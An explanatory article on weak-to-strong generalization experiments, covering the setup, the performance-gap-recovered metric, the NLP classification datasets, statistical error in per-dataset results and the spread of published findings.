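# Why weak-to-strong gains differ between NLP classification datasets

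## The experiment and the datasets

When researchers fine-tune a large language model on the output of a smaller, less accurate one, the large model often becomes more accurate than the smaller one. This effect is called weak-to-strong generalization. Fine-tuning means taking a model that has already learned from a large body of general text and training it further on examples of a single task. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, named the effect and tested it on chess puzzles, on the human preference data behind ChatGPT, and on 22 text classification datasets from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with ordinary language.

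Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, use the experiment to simulate people supervising models more capable than themselves. The small model plays the role of the people. Because the researchers have the true answers, they can measure how much more accurate the large model is than the flawed labels it was trained on.

Fine-tuning trains the large model to reproduce the small model's labels, including the mistakes, so the large model might not outperform the small one at all. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data it should imitate the small model perfectly and gain nothing. They explain the gains they do see by arguing that a large pretrained model already represents most of what the task requires. If so, the labels only have to identify the task, and even labels with many errors can do that.

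### One run, step by step

For a single dataset and a single pair of models, the experiment has four steps.

1. Split the dataset in two and fine-tune the small model on the true labels of the first half. The result is the *weak supervisor*.
2. Run the weak supervisor on the second half and record its predictions. These are the *weak labels*.
3. Fine-tune the large model on the second half, with the weak labels in place of the true ones. The result is the *strong student*.
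4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on true labels. This copy is the *strong ceiling*, a reference for what the large model could reach with perfect supervision.

The researchers then test all three models on the same examples, which none of them trained on, and score the models' predictions against the true labels.

The split in step 1 is needed because the small model has already seen the answers to its own training examples. Its predictions on them would be more accurate than on new examples, so the student would receive supervision that is too good. For the same reason, Burns and colleagues keep related items, such as several items about one question, in the same half. The weak labels are also "soft", meaning that the student receives the supervisor's class probabilities, say 0.8 for yes and 0.2 for no, instead of just "yes". A wrong label therefore influences the student less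 when the supervisor's confidence in it is low.

To turn a text generator into a classifier, they replace its last layer, which normally scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that has two outputs. They fine-tune for two passes over the data, stopping early if accuracy on a held-out validation set stops improving. The validation set also has weak labels, so the true labels affect neither what the student learns nor when training stops.

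EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) as supervisor and Llama 3 8B (eight billion) as student. It used four sets of data: a training set with true labels for the supervisor, a training set with weak labels for the student, a validation set with weak labels for early stopping, and a test set with true labels. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI report accuracy, the share of test items a model gets right. EleutherAI instead reports ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which needs no cut-off between yes and no. The two groups' scores therefore cannot be compared directly.

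### Absolute gain and performance gap recovered

Suppose that on some dataset the supervisor scores 70%, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%. The *absolute gain* is the student's score minus the supervisor's, here 10 percentage points. The *performance gap* is the ceiling's score minus the supervisor's, here 20 points. Burns and colleagues divide the first by the second and call the result *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

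PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor) = (80 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.5

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have if trained on only true labels. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor and exceeds 1 when the student beats that ceiling.

The absolute gain is the number of extra correct answers per hundred. PGR divides that gain by the performance gap, which is the improvement available. This makes PGR the more natural measure for comparing an easy dataset with a hard one, but it becomes erratic when the gap is small.

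### The 22 datasets

The datasets in OpenAI's study are all public benchmarks that researchers had built for other purposes. They fall into nine groups based on what their items test, and the groups vary widely in size.

| Group | Datasets | Yes/no question behind an item |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | ETHICS Justice, Deontology, Virtue, Utilitarianism | Is this reason, excuse or duty reasonable? Does this trait fit the character? Is this scenario the more pleasant one? |
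| Commonsense | HellaSwag, MCTACO, PIQA, Social IQa | Is this a plausible ending, timing, household method or social reaction? |
| Reading comprehension | BoolQ, CosmosQA, DREAM, MultiRC, QuAIL | Given this passage or dialogue, is this answer right? |
| Science questions | OpenBookQA, QuaRTz, SciQ | Is this the right answer to the question? |
| Inference | ANLI (round 2) | Does the second statement follow from the first? |
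| Paraphrase | PAWS | Do these two sentences mean the same? |
| Grammar | CoLA | Is this a grammatical English sentence? |
| Word sense | WiC | Does this word have the same sense in both sentences? |
| Sentiment | SST-2, Twitter Sentiment | Is the sentiment positive? |

The boundaries between some of these groups are not sharp. CosmosQA gives the model a passage, but its questions depend on common sense as much as on the text. Four of the groups contain only one dataset each, so it will be hard to tell whether a result on CoLA, for example, applies to grammar tasks in general or only to that dataset.

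The ethics tasks come from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). In one item of the virtue task, a man named Eric sees someone running towards the elevator and holds the door with his foot. The correct answer is yes when this scenario is paired with the trait "polite" and no when it is paired with "rude". The crowd workers who wrote the scenarios also wrote slightly altered versions of them, and in the altered version of this one, Eric presses the button that closes the door. This small change in wording changes the correct trait, so a model cannot identify it just from the mention of an elevator.

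Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built the paraphrase dataset, PAWS, on a similar principle. One of its pairs is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", which contain exactly the same words but are not paraphrases. After fine-tuning on ordinary pairs of questions from Quora, the language model BERT scored over 90% on such pairs but 33% on PAWS pairs from the same source, because it had learned to treat questions that share words as having the same meaning. Adding PAWS examples to the training data raised its PAWS score to 85%.

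*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) gathers several tasks into a benchmark. One of them, WiC, tests whether a word has the same sense in two contexts. For example, "board" has different senses in "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows", so the label is no. CoLA and SST-2 belong to an earlier collection, *GLUE* (2018), and use single sentences. CoLA's sentences come from books and articles on linguistic theory, and SST-2's come from film reviews.

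The "true labels" are human judgements, which some of the dataset makers filtered strictly. Hendrycks and colleagues had more workers relabel the ethics scenarios and discarded scenarios with low agreement, because they wanted clear cases and no moral dilemmas. Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least four of five raters agreed. On datasets like these, most of the error in the weak labels should come from the supervisor rather than the annotators.

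Datasets in the same group can still differ in important ways, as the two sets of school science questions do. The Allen Institute for AI, which published both, says that OpenBookQA's 5,957 questions are designed so that a text-retrieval program and a word co-occurrence program both get them wrong. SciQ has no such filter, and Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, found that the neural models they tried on its multiple-choice version did not beat plain retrieval.

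SciQ also has two forms, with and without the paragraph of supporting evidence that accompanies most of its 13,679 questions. The sample item on the Allen Institute for AI's *SciQ Dataset* (2017) page asks what compounds that can accept electrons are called, and its paragraph gives the answer ("oxidants") in nearly the same words as the question. Including the paragraph turns the item from a test of chemistry into a reading exercise. EleutherAI ran both forms as separate datasets, so comparing two results for "SciQ" requires checking which form each one used.

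OpenAI's list of sources credits the Twitter dataset to "Zhang et al. (2019)", the same citation as PAWS. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the conference version of the study (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), instead links to a corpus of tweets on a site named Thinknook. The citation looks like a mistake, so the link is the better guide for a replication.

### From multiple choice to yes or no

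About half of the datasets began as multiple-choice tests, and a classifier with two outputs cannot take a test with four options. Burns and colleagues therefore break each question up. A question with *k* candidate answers becomes *k* separate items, each of which pairs the question with one answer, and the label is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. One of the SciQ questions that Welbl and colleagues print runs "What is the least dangerous radioactive decay?", and it has four options:

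| Item | Label |
|---|---|
| Question + "alpha decay" | 1 (yes) |
| Question + "beta decay" | 0 (no) |
| Question + "gamma decay" | 0 (no) |
| Question + "zeta decay" | 0 (no) |

The correct output is "no" for three of the four items, so a model that always outputs "no" would score 75% without knowing any physics. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues keep equal numbers of correct and wrong answers for each question, which here means the alpha item and one of the other three. A model that always gives the same output or guesses at random then scores 50% on average. Burns and colleagues also balance the test sets and trim other imbalanced datasets, so chance accuracy is 50% on all 22 datasets.

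Some questions have more than one correct answer. In a MultiRC example that Wang and colleagues reproduce, Susan invites five friends to her birthday party, one of them falls ill, and all five eventually come. The question is whether the sick friend recovered. Three of the five candidate answers are right and two are wrong, so a balanced version can include at most two of each. These four question-answer pairs would share the same paragraph and question. If two were in the supervisor's half of the data and two in the student's, the supervisor would be labelling pairs whose answers it had more or less seen, so related pairs have to stay in the same half.

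Some of the datasets were not originally yes/no tasks. ANLI has three classes, since the second statement can follow from the first, contradict it, or do neither, and Burns and colleagues merge the last two into "no". The utilitarianism task was originally a ranking task. Workers wrote pairs of scenarios and marked the more pleasant one, and Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to score each scenario, then checked whether the scores put each pair in the right order. Burns and colleagues do not explain in their preprocessing notes how they turned this ranking into yes/no items, so two replications could reasonably do it differently.

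The conversion changes what a score such as 80% means. Random guessing scores 25% on the original SciQ, where a model can compare four options, but 50% on the converted version, where it sees one answer at a time. The usable range also shrinks to between 50% and 100%, so a weak supervisor at 60% is only ten points above chance.

### A median over 22 datasets

The best-known result of OpenAI's study is that GPT-4, fine-tuned on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor, typically recovers about half of the performance gap on NLP tasks. This figure is a median over 22 datasets. Burns and colleagues plot this median for each of many pairs of models, drawn from a family that spans seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

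The median of 22 ranked values is midway between the eleventh and the twelfth, and the other twenty can vary widely without changing it. The median PGR would be about 0.5 if every dataset had a PGR close to 0.5, but also if ten datasets had a PGR of 0, two had 0.5 and ten had 1. In the first case, a researcher could expect to recover about half of the gap on a new dataset, while in the second, the median would be a poor forecast for almost any dataset. Readers also cannot calculate the median PGR from the median accuracies in the same figure, because the dataset in the middle for the supervisor may not be in the middle for the student or the ceiling.

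Burns and colleagues plot each dataset separately in an appendix, but for confidentiality they replace the names with numbers in a random order. A reader can see that the curves differ but can't tell which one belongs to PAWS and which to SciQ. EleutherAI ran the same datasets on open models and remarked that results "seem to vary strongly across datasets", but did not identify the cause. The questions are what makes the gain large on one dataset and small or absent on another, and how much of the difference is real.

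## Measuring the gain on one dataset

Two datasets can have quite different PGRs even if the student does equally well on both, because every score comes from a finite test set and a particular training run. How much the PGR can vary for these reasons depends mainly on the performance gap. If the gap is only a point or two, a handful of test items can move the PGR from 0 to 1.

### Two datasets with a PGR of 0.5

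Take two invented datasets, each with 1,000 test items.

| Dataset | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Absolute gain | Performance gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | 70.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 10.0 points | 20.0 points | 0.5 |
| Narrow gap | 88.0% | 88.5% | 89.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point | 0.5 |

On the narrow-gap dataset, the student got five more items right than its supervisor. Five fewer correct answers would have made the PGR 0, and five more would have made it 1.

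Whether five items is a lot depends on how often the two models disagree. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test items as a random sample from a much larger population of possible items. The standard error is then the typical amount by which a score would change if someone drew a different sample. To compare two models on the same items, he recommends taking the difference item by item: +1 if only the student is right, −1 if only the supervisor is right, and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the accuracy difference is the standard deviation of these values divided by the square root of the number of items. On a yes/no task this becomes

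SE = √((d − δ²) / n)

where *d* is the share of items on which the models disagree, *δ* is the difference in accuracy and *n* is the number of items. With 10% disagreement and 1,000 items, the standard error is about 1 percentage point. The student's lead of half a point on the narrow-gap dataset is therefore well within the noise.

This paired calculation is worth the small extra effort, because treating two scores of about 88% as independent raises the standard error of their difference from 1 point to about 1.45, which is equivalent to discarding half of the test set. Pairing helps most when the models succeed and fail on the same items. That is likely here, since the student learns from the supervisor's labels, and Burns and colleagues found that the two often agree on a larger share of test items than the supervisor gets right.

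### The error of a ratio

The gap has an error too, and PGR inherits both. The usual way to combine them is the delta method, which replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation near the measured values:

Var(PGR) ≈ [Var(gain) − 2 × PGR × Cov(gain, gap) + PGR² × Var(gap)] / gap²

The standard error of PGR is the square root of this variance. The covariance term matters because the gain and the gap both subtract the supervisor's score. If a test set is unusually hard for the supervisor, both go up, and part of the error cancels in their ratio.

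For the narrow-gap dataset, suppose each pair of models disagrees on 10% of items. The bracket is then (0.10 − 0.05 + 0.025) / 1,000, whose square root is 0.87 points. Dividing by the gap of 1 point gives a standard error of 0.87 for a PGR of 0.5. Disagreement must be higher on the wide-gap dataset, because two models whose accuracies differ by 20 points must disagree on at least 20% of items. If the supervisor and ceiling disagree on 30% of items and each of the other pairs disagrees on 20%, the bracket is (0.19 − 0.13 + 0.065) / 1,000, whose square root is 1.1 points. Dividing by the gap of 20 points gives a standard error of about 0.06. The noise in the scores is similar on the two datasets, but the standard error of the PGR is about fifteen times larger on the narrow-gap one.

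Intermediate gaps are more common in practice and easier to misread. With 10% disagreement between each pair of models, the standard error of the PGR is about 0.09 at a gap of 10 points and 0.17 at a gap of 5. If two datasets have 5-point gaps and the same true PGR of 0.5, their measured PGRs will differ by at least 0.4 about one time in ten. Measured PGRs of 0.3 and 0.7 are therefore weak evidence that two such datasets have different true PGRs.

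Real experiments show the same pattern. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used the image classifier AlexNet to supervise a stronger vision model, and repeated the experiment over five random splits of the data. The standard deviation of PGR across the splits was 0.057 on ordinary photographs (a gap of about 8 points), 0.018 on photographs with altered colour saturation (14 points), and 0.003 on photographs with artificial fog (33 points). The trend isn't perfectly regular, since photographs with motion blur had a gap of 23 points and a standard deviation of 0.019, but the largest standard deviation did occur at the smallest gap.

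The delta method stops working when the performance gap is close to zero. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has no mean or variance, because the denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero. The formula is safe only if the denominator stays well away from zero. For 95% confidence limits, his rule is that the denominator's standard error should be less than a third of its value, so a standard error of 1 point requires a gap of more than 3 points. The narrow-gap dataset falls far short of this, so even the standard error of 0.87 is only a rough indication. The dataset would need about 9,000 test items to meet the rule, and about 75,000 to reduce the standard error of its PGR to 0.1.

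In *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018) simulated 10,000 samples in each of several settings, including yes/no data. The delta method's 95% intervals contained the true ratio 93 to 95% of the time, even with just 20 observations. But in every setting, the denominator's standard error was less than a quarter of its value. The result therefore supports using the formula on the wide-gap dataset but is not evidence either way for the narrow-gap one.

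An older method by the statistician Fieller works with small denominators. For each candidate value *r* of the PGR, it computes gain − *r* × gap and keeps *r* if the result is not significantly different from zero. When the gap is clearly positive, the values it keeps form an ordinary interval. When the gap could be zero, they extend to infinity, and on the narrow-gap dataset the method excludes no value of PGR. Franz argues that this is correct because any method that always returns a finite interval can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence. He recalculated one published ratio whose denominator was barely distinguishable from zero, and Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while the other methods he applied gave limits below 10.

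### The paired bootstrap

For most datasets, the paired bootstrap is simpler and safer than the formula. It resamples the test set and needs only the three models' predictions for each item.

1. Draw as many items from the test set as it contains, with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all.
2. For every item drawn, keep the results of all three models together.
3. Calculate the three scores, the absolute gain, the gap and the PGR on this new sample.
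4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Step 2 makes the bootstrap paired. Each sample scores all three models on the same items, so the bootstrap automatically accounts for the covariance between their scores. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, where the formula works just as well, but accepts it when the estimator or the sampling scheme is complicated. PGR on these datasets meets both conditions, because PGR is a ratio and many of the items come in linked groups.

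Yes/no items made from the same multiple-choice question, or from questions about the same passage, are not independent, so step 1 should draw whole questions, or whole passages where questions share one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, handles grouped items this way. When Miller accounted for grouping in evaluations of Anthropic models, the standard error grew by a factor of 1.1 on RACE-H, 1.9 on MGSM and 3.05 on DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage. A factor of 3 means that the test set is only as informative as one with a ninth as many independent items. DREAM, QuAIL and MultiRC also have multiple questions per passage, so treating their items as independent is risky.

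Grouping items by question can also reduce the estimated error. If each question contributes one right and one wrong answer, a model that says "yes" to every item scores exactly 50% on any sample of questions, so its true sampling error is zero. A bootstrap over single items would give a sizeable error, but a bootstrap over questions correctly gives zero.

The ordinary bootstrap is also unreliable when the gap is tiny. Like the delta method, it always gives a finite interval, and Franz found in simulations that both methods fail in the same region. However, counting the resamples in which the gap is zero or negative is an easy way to detect the problem. On the narrow-gap dataset, this would happen in about one resample in six, leaving PGR undefined or with the wrong sign. If there are more than a few such resamples, the researcher should report the absolute gain with its interval and either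 leave PGR out or use Fieller's method. Franz also recommends Hwang's bootstrap version of Fieller's method, which resamples the test statistic instead of the ratio.

### More items or more runs

All of these calculations treat the three models as fixed. If the researcher trained them again with a different random order of examples or a different split of the data, the models and their scores would be slightly different. The random choices in a run usually depend on a number called the seed, so this is called seed variation. A larger test set doesn't reduce it, so the researcher has to train the models again and average the results.

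The variation between training runs differs enormously from one experiment to another. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) gives standard deviations of about 0.1 to 0.6 points over three runs, for models of 8 and 14 billion parameters fine-tuned on ordinary text. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) reports much larger variation in text classifiers trained with 100 different seeds. On one sentiment dataset, the language model XLNet's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of over 0.2. Resampling the test data produced standard deviations only around a tenth as large as those between seeds, so an error bar based on the test set alone would have left out nearly all of the uncertainty.

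More test items reduce the error from the test set, while more training runs reduce the error from retraining. Suppose that retraining changes each model's accuracy by 0.3 points, independently. At a PGR of 0.5, the error depends on how far the student's score strays from the midpoint between supervisor and ceiling, which would vary by about 0.37 points from run to run. On the narrow-gap dataset the error from the test set was 0.87 points, so the total is about 0.94. Averaging ten runs would lower the total only to 0.88 points, whereas ten times as many test items would halve it. For XLNet, more runs would help more than more test items.

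A full repeat covers the supervisor, its labels, the student and the ceiling. Repeating only the student's training is not enough, because an unusually good or bad supervisor affects both the weak labels and the baseline. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The equivalent here, which adds little compute, is to train the supervisor twice on the same data and measure the "gain" of one copy over the other. A student's gain that is no larger than this needs no further explanation.

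Published weak-to-strong studies that state the number of runs use only a few. Jeon and colleagues average over ten runs for their main image experiments and three for text. In the text experiments for which they report standard deviations, ordinary students vary by 0.04 to 0.15 points, so the averages look stable. But a standard deviation estimated from three runs is imprecise. If scores are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate, compared with 0.7 to 1.8 times for ten runs. Burns and colleagues specify the number of epochs, the batch size and the stopping rule for their NLP experiments, but don't say how many runs they did. EleutherAI's write-up doesn't mention repeated runs either. In both studies, part of any difference between two datasets could therefore come from variation between runs.

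### Accuracy and ROC AUC

The choice of score can change the sign of the gain. Accuracy depends on the cut-off between yes and no, normally a probability of 0.5, while ROC AUC depends only on how the model ranks the items. Here is a test set of four positive and four negative items, with the probability of "yes" from each model:

| Model | Positive items | Negative items | Accuracy | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
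| Supervisor | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 | 75% | 0.81 |
| Student | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.30 | 62.5% | 1.00 |

The supervisor misclassifies one positive and one negative item. It correctly ranks 13 of the 16 pairs of a positive and a negative item, which gives an AUC of 13/16. The student ranks all 16 pairs correctly, but its probabilities are too high overall, so it classifies three of the four negative items as positive. Its accuracy gain is −12.5 points and its AUC gain is +0.19. If the ceiling classifies all eight items correctly, the same student predictions give a PGR of −0.5 on accuracy and 1 on AUC.

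With the cut-off at 0.72 instead of 0.5, the student would classify every example correctly. Whether accuracy or AUC is the better measure depends on the purpose of the experiment. Someone with a small set of true labels could find the better cut-off, and AUC shows what they could then achieve. Someone with only weak labels may have no way of knowing that the cut-off is wrong, and would get 62.5% accuracy. The second situation is closer to the one the experiment is supposed to simulate, which is an argument for accuracy, but AUC is the better diagnostic of what the student has learned. If a dataset has a negative accuracy gain and a positive AUC gain, the cut-off is probably the problem, so it is worth checking before looking for an explanation in the content of the task.

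AUC and accuracy also respond differently to easy datasets. If models score the positive item higher in nearly every pair of one positive and one negative item, their AUCs are all close to 1, but their accuracies at a cut-off of 0.5 can still differ. A dataset can therefore show almost no gap in EleutherAI's AUC results and still have a usable gap in accuracy. The paired bootstrap works unchanged for AUC, as long as each resample contains both positive and negative items.

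### Summarising many datasets

Four summaries are in use or easy to calculate: the mean PGR, the median PGR, the mean gain divided by the mean gap, and the mean absolute gain. They can disagree a lot, as in Jeon and colleagues' experiments on Amazon reviews, which cover five combinations of models and data with gaps from 1.6 to 9.3 points. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels with a Bayesian method that combines three supervisors and performed badly in all five settings.

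| Summary over five settings | Ordinary fine-tuning | Bayesian ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Mean PGR | 0.35 | −1.26 |
| Median PGR | 0.31 | −0.78 |
| Mean gain / mean gap | 0.37 | −0.87 |
| Mean absolute gain | +1.6 points | −3.6 points |

For ordinary fine-tuning, the choice between the three ratios hardly matters. For the ensemble, the mean PGR is much worse than the other two because of two settings with gaps under 2 points, where PGR was −2.18 and −2.63. The student's largest loss of accuracy was 7.3 points below its supervisor, but the gap in that setting was 9.3 points, so PGR was only −0.78. The student lost less than half as much accuracy in the setting with a PGR of −2.18.

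The mean PGR is therefore a poor default for any collection that includes small gaps. Franz's simulations show that averaging individual ratios can give biased and very noisy results even when the average denominator is far from zero. Trimming the most extreme ratios reduced the noise but did not remove the bias. Extreme values also make PGRs hard to plot, and EleutherAI had to cut some extremely low ones off one of its charts.

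Dividing the mean gain by the mean gap is far more stable than averaging the PGRs directly. It is equivalent to a gap-weighted average of the PGRs. The narrow-gap dataset from the beginning of this section would get a twentieth of the weight of the wide-gap one, which is about right given how little information it provides about PGR. However, a few datasets with large gaps can dominate the result, so it describes the share of the total gap recovered, not the PGR of a typical dataset. The median PGR describes a typical dataset and is robust to outliers, so it is a reasonable headline figure if the individual results are reported alongside it. The mean absolute gain doesn't become extreme when gaps are small, but it will be low for a collection of easy datasets however well the students do.

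The standard deviation of the PGRs measures the spread, which none of the four does, but it also includes measurement error. A rough correction is to subtract the average squared standard error from the observed variance. If 22 datasets have PGRs with a standard deviation of 0.25 and each has a standard error of 0.17, the real differences between them have a standard deviation of about 0.18, and nearly half of the observed variance is noise. The correction only makes sense for datasets whose gaps are large enough for the PGR to have a standard error, so the others have to be removed first.

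Among 22 datasets with no true gain, about one would show a significant gain or loss at the 5% level by chance. *evalci* adjusts for this by applying standard corrections for multiple comparisons to every comparison made, not just those the researcher chose to highlight.

### What a per-dataset table should report

Miller suggests printing the number of items and the standard error with every score, the number of groups where items are linked, and a confidence interval for each paired difference. For a weak-to-strong experiment, the paired differences are the gain and the gap. The two invented datasets would look like this, if all of their items are independent:

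| | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Test items (independent groups) | 1,000 (1,000) | 1,000 (1,000) |
| Supervisor / student / ceiling accuracy | 70.0 / 80.0 / 90.0% | 88.0 / 88.5 / 89.0% |
| Absolute gain (95% interval) | 10.0 (7.3 to 12.7) points | 0.5 (−1.5 to 2.5) points |
| Performance gap (95% interval) | 20.0 (16.8 to 23.2) points | 1.0 (−1.0 to 3.0) points |
| PGR (95% interval) | 0.50 (0.39 to 0.61) | not estimated |

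A full table would add the ROC AUC of all three models, the number of complete training runs and the standard deviation of the gain across those runs. It should also identify the exact form of the dataset, such as SciQ with or without its supporting paragraph. Only the three models' separate scores are essential. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which builds on OpenAI's code, reports accuracy alongside PGR, so readers can see whether a high PGR comes from a large gain or a small gap. If the researchers also publish the predictions for each item, anyone can run the bootstrap, switch from accuracy to AUC or choose a different summary without training any models.

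## How wide the spread is in published results

With the same two models and the same training method, PGR can be 0.46 on one dataset and 0.04 on another. Those figures come from a paper that covers only three datasets, but it is one of the few that give numbers for named datasets. OpenAI's study covers 22 datasets but anonymizes them, and EleutherAI's replication shows its results for named datasets only in charts.

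### OpenAI's unnamed datasets

OpenAI's 2023 study (Burns et al.) used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, which share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data but vary in size. The family doesn't include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor in the study is a private model with roughly GPT-2's ability. Outsiders can't rerun the experiment with it.

With ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, the median PGR over the 22 datasets was above 0.2 even for very weak supervisors. It rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 0.5 for the largest students. It was about 0.25 for the smallest supervisor paired with the largest student. The PGR of a typical dataset can therefore double when only the models change, so two datasets can be compared fairly only if both use the same pair of models.

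The other two settings in the study differed even more. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor and student were close in size. It also fell as the student grew, whereas it rose on the NLP datasets. On the preference data used for ChatGPT, PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

Burns and colleagues also plot test accuracy against the student's pretraining compute for each NLP dataset, coloured by supervisor. They describe PGRs across the whole study as "almost universally positive". On some datasets, however, larger models score lower even when they train on true labels, a pattern known as inverse scaling. The ceiling used to calculate PGR therefore falls as the student grows.

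Every figure uses the same numbers in place of dataset names, so a reader can match a dataset's accuracy curves with a separate chart of how its students overfit to the weak labels. A reader can also tell from the numbers that Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on datasets 5 to 12 and not on the other 14. The numbers give no other information about a dataset.

OpenAI's charts don't name the datasets, so outsiders can't use the largest published set of results to explain the spread. To find out whether larger datasets gain more, for example, a researcher would need to plot each dataset's gain against its number of training examples. The charts give the gains and the original dataset papers give the sizes, but the researcher can't match them without the names. The same is true of label balance, task type and every other property. Someone could try to guess the names from the ceilings,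 since an easy sentiment dataset such as SST-2 presumably has a high one. But several datasets probably have similar ceilings, and only OpenAI could confirm a guess.

### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI ran its 2024 replication on 25 datasets: OpenAI's 22, a second copy of SciQ, and two additions. It used a single pair of models, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B, so differences in results between datasets cannot come from a change of models.

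It trained both models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small number of added ones. The rank, which controls how many weights are added, was 8. Training lasted three passes over the data, with an effective batch size of 32 and a lower learning rate for the student than for the supervisor.

All three models scored above 0.999 on four datasets, which EleutherAI excluded from its further results. PGR was positive on all of the other 21. If the true gain were zero on every dataset and the results were independent, all 21 would be positive about once in two million attempts. The results aren't fully independent, because they all come from one pair of models and two of the datasets are versions of SciQ, but chance is still not a plausible explanation.

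A consistent sign doesn't show how much the PGRs vary in size, and EleutherAI's charts are the only published record of that variation. The code is public and saves both accuracy and AUC for each dataset, so anyone with enough computing power could produce the missing table of PGRs.

EleutherAI's main result also departs from ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. Its default training target gives equal weight to the supervisor's label and the student's own current prediction, rounded to yes or no. This version of OpenAI's confidence loss makes the student less likely to copy the supervisor's mistakes. EleutherAI found only weak evidence that including the student's prediction helps at this model size, but it could still matter on individual datasets.

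### Results on named datasets

The same few datasets recur in later papers partly because of OpenAI's public code. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, note that the code comes with five datasets: SciQ, BoolQ, CosmosQA, Amazon Polarity (positive or negative product reviews) and Anthropic's human preference data. They leave out the Anthropic data because no model seems to do better than random guessing on it in OpenAI's results with this code. Amazon Polarity is not one of the 22 datasets in OpenAI's study.

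The most useful numbers are in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which proposes a new training method but also reports ordinary fine-tuning as a baseline. The experiments use OpenAI's code with at most 20,000 examples from each dataset, half for the supervisor and half for the student. Qwen-14B is always the student, and the supervisor is either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B. The sample SciQ items in the paper have no supporting paragraph, so the experiments appear to use the harder form of the dataset.

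*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) adds a third pair of models for CosmosQA, with 5,000 training examples for each model and 1,000 test items. The last row of the table gives its results with and without an auxiliary loss. The supervisor's accuracy in that row is calculated back from the PGR.

| Dataset | Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Absolute gain | PGR |
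|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 → Qwen-14B | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 13.2 points | 0.46 |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 → Qwen-14B | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 4.8 points | 0.21 |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 → Qwen-14B | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 1.0 point | 0.04 |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-14B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 4.3 points | 0.45 |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-14B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 2.2 points | 0.21 |
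| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-14B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 89.9% | 1.9 points | 0.18 |
| CosmosQA | OPT-1.3B → Qwen-7B | about 64% | 68.7% / 70.4% | 84.7% | about 4.5 / 6 points | 0.22 / 0.30 |

The contrast between SciQ and BoolQ is the clearest evidence that the spread is real. GPT-2, as supervisor, scores about 65% on both datasets, and their ceilings are only 3.5 points apart. Yet the student gains 13.2 points on SciQ and 1.0 on BoolQ, so the accuracy of the weak labels and the size of the performance gap can't explain much of the difference.

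*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives no error bars, but the test set sizes allow a rough estimate of the sampling error. The SciQ scores in the table are all multiples of 0.1 points, which fits a test set of 1,000 items. If all three test sets are that size and the models disagree at plausible rates, each PGR has a standard error of about 0.05 with GPT-2 as supervisor and 0.1 with Qwen-1.8B. SciQ's lead over BoolQ is then about six standard errors with GPT-2 and two with Qwen-1.8B. The difference between CosmosQA and BoolQ is between two and three standard errors with GPT-2, but with Qwen-1.8B it is small enough to easily be noise.

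The standard deviation of PGR across the three datasets is 0.21 with GPT-2 as supervisor and 0.15 with Qwen-1.8B. Subtracting the estimated test-set noise leaves the GPT-2 figure almost unchanged and reduces the Qwen-1.8B figure to about 0.12. Three datasets are too few for a precise estimate of the spread, and these figures still include any variation between training runs.

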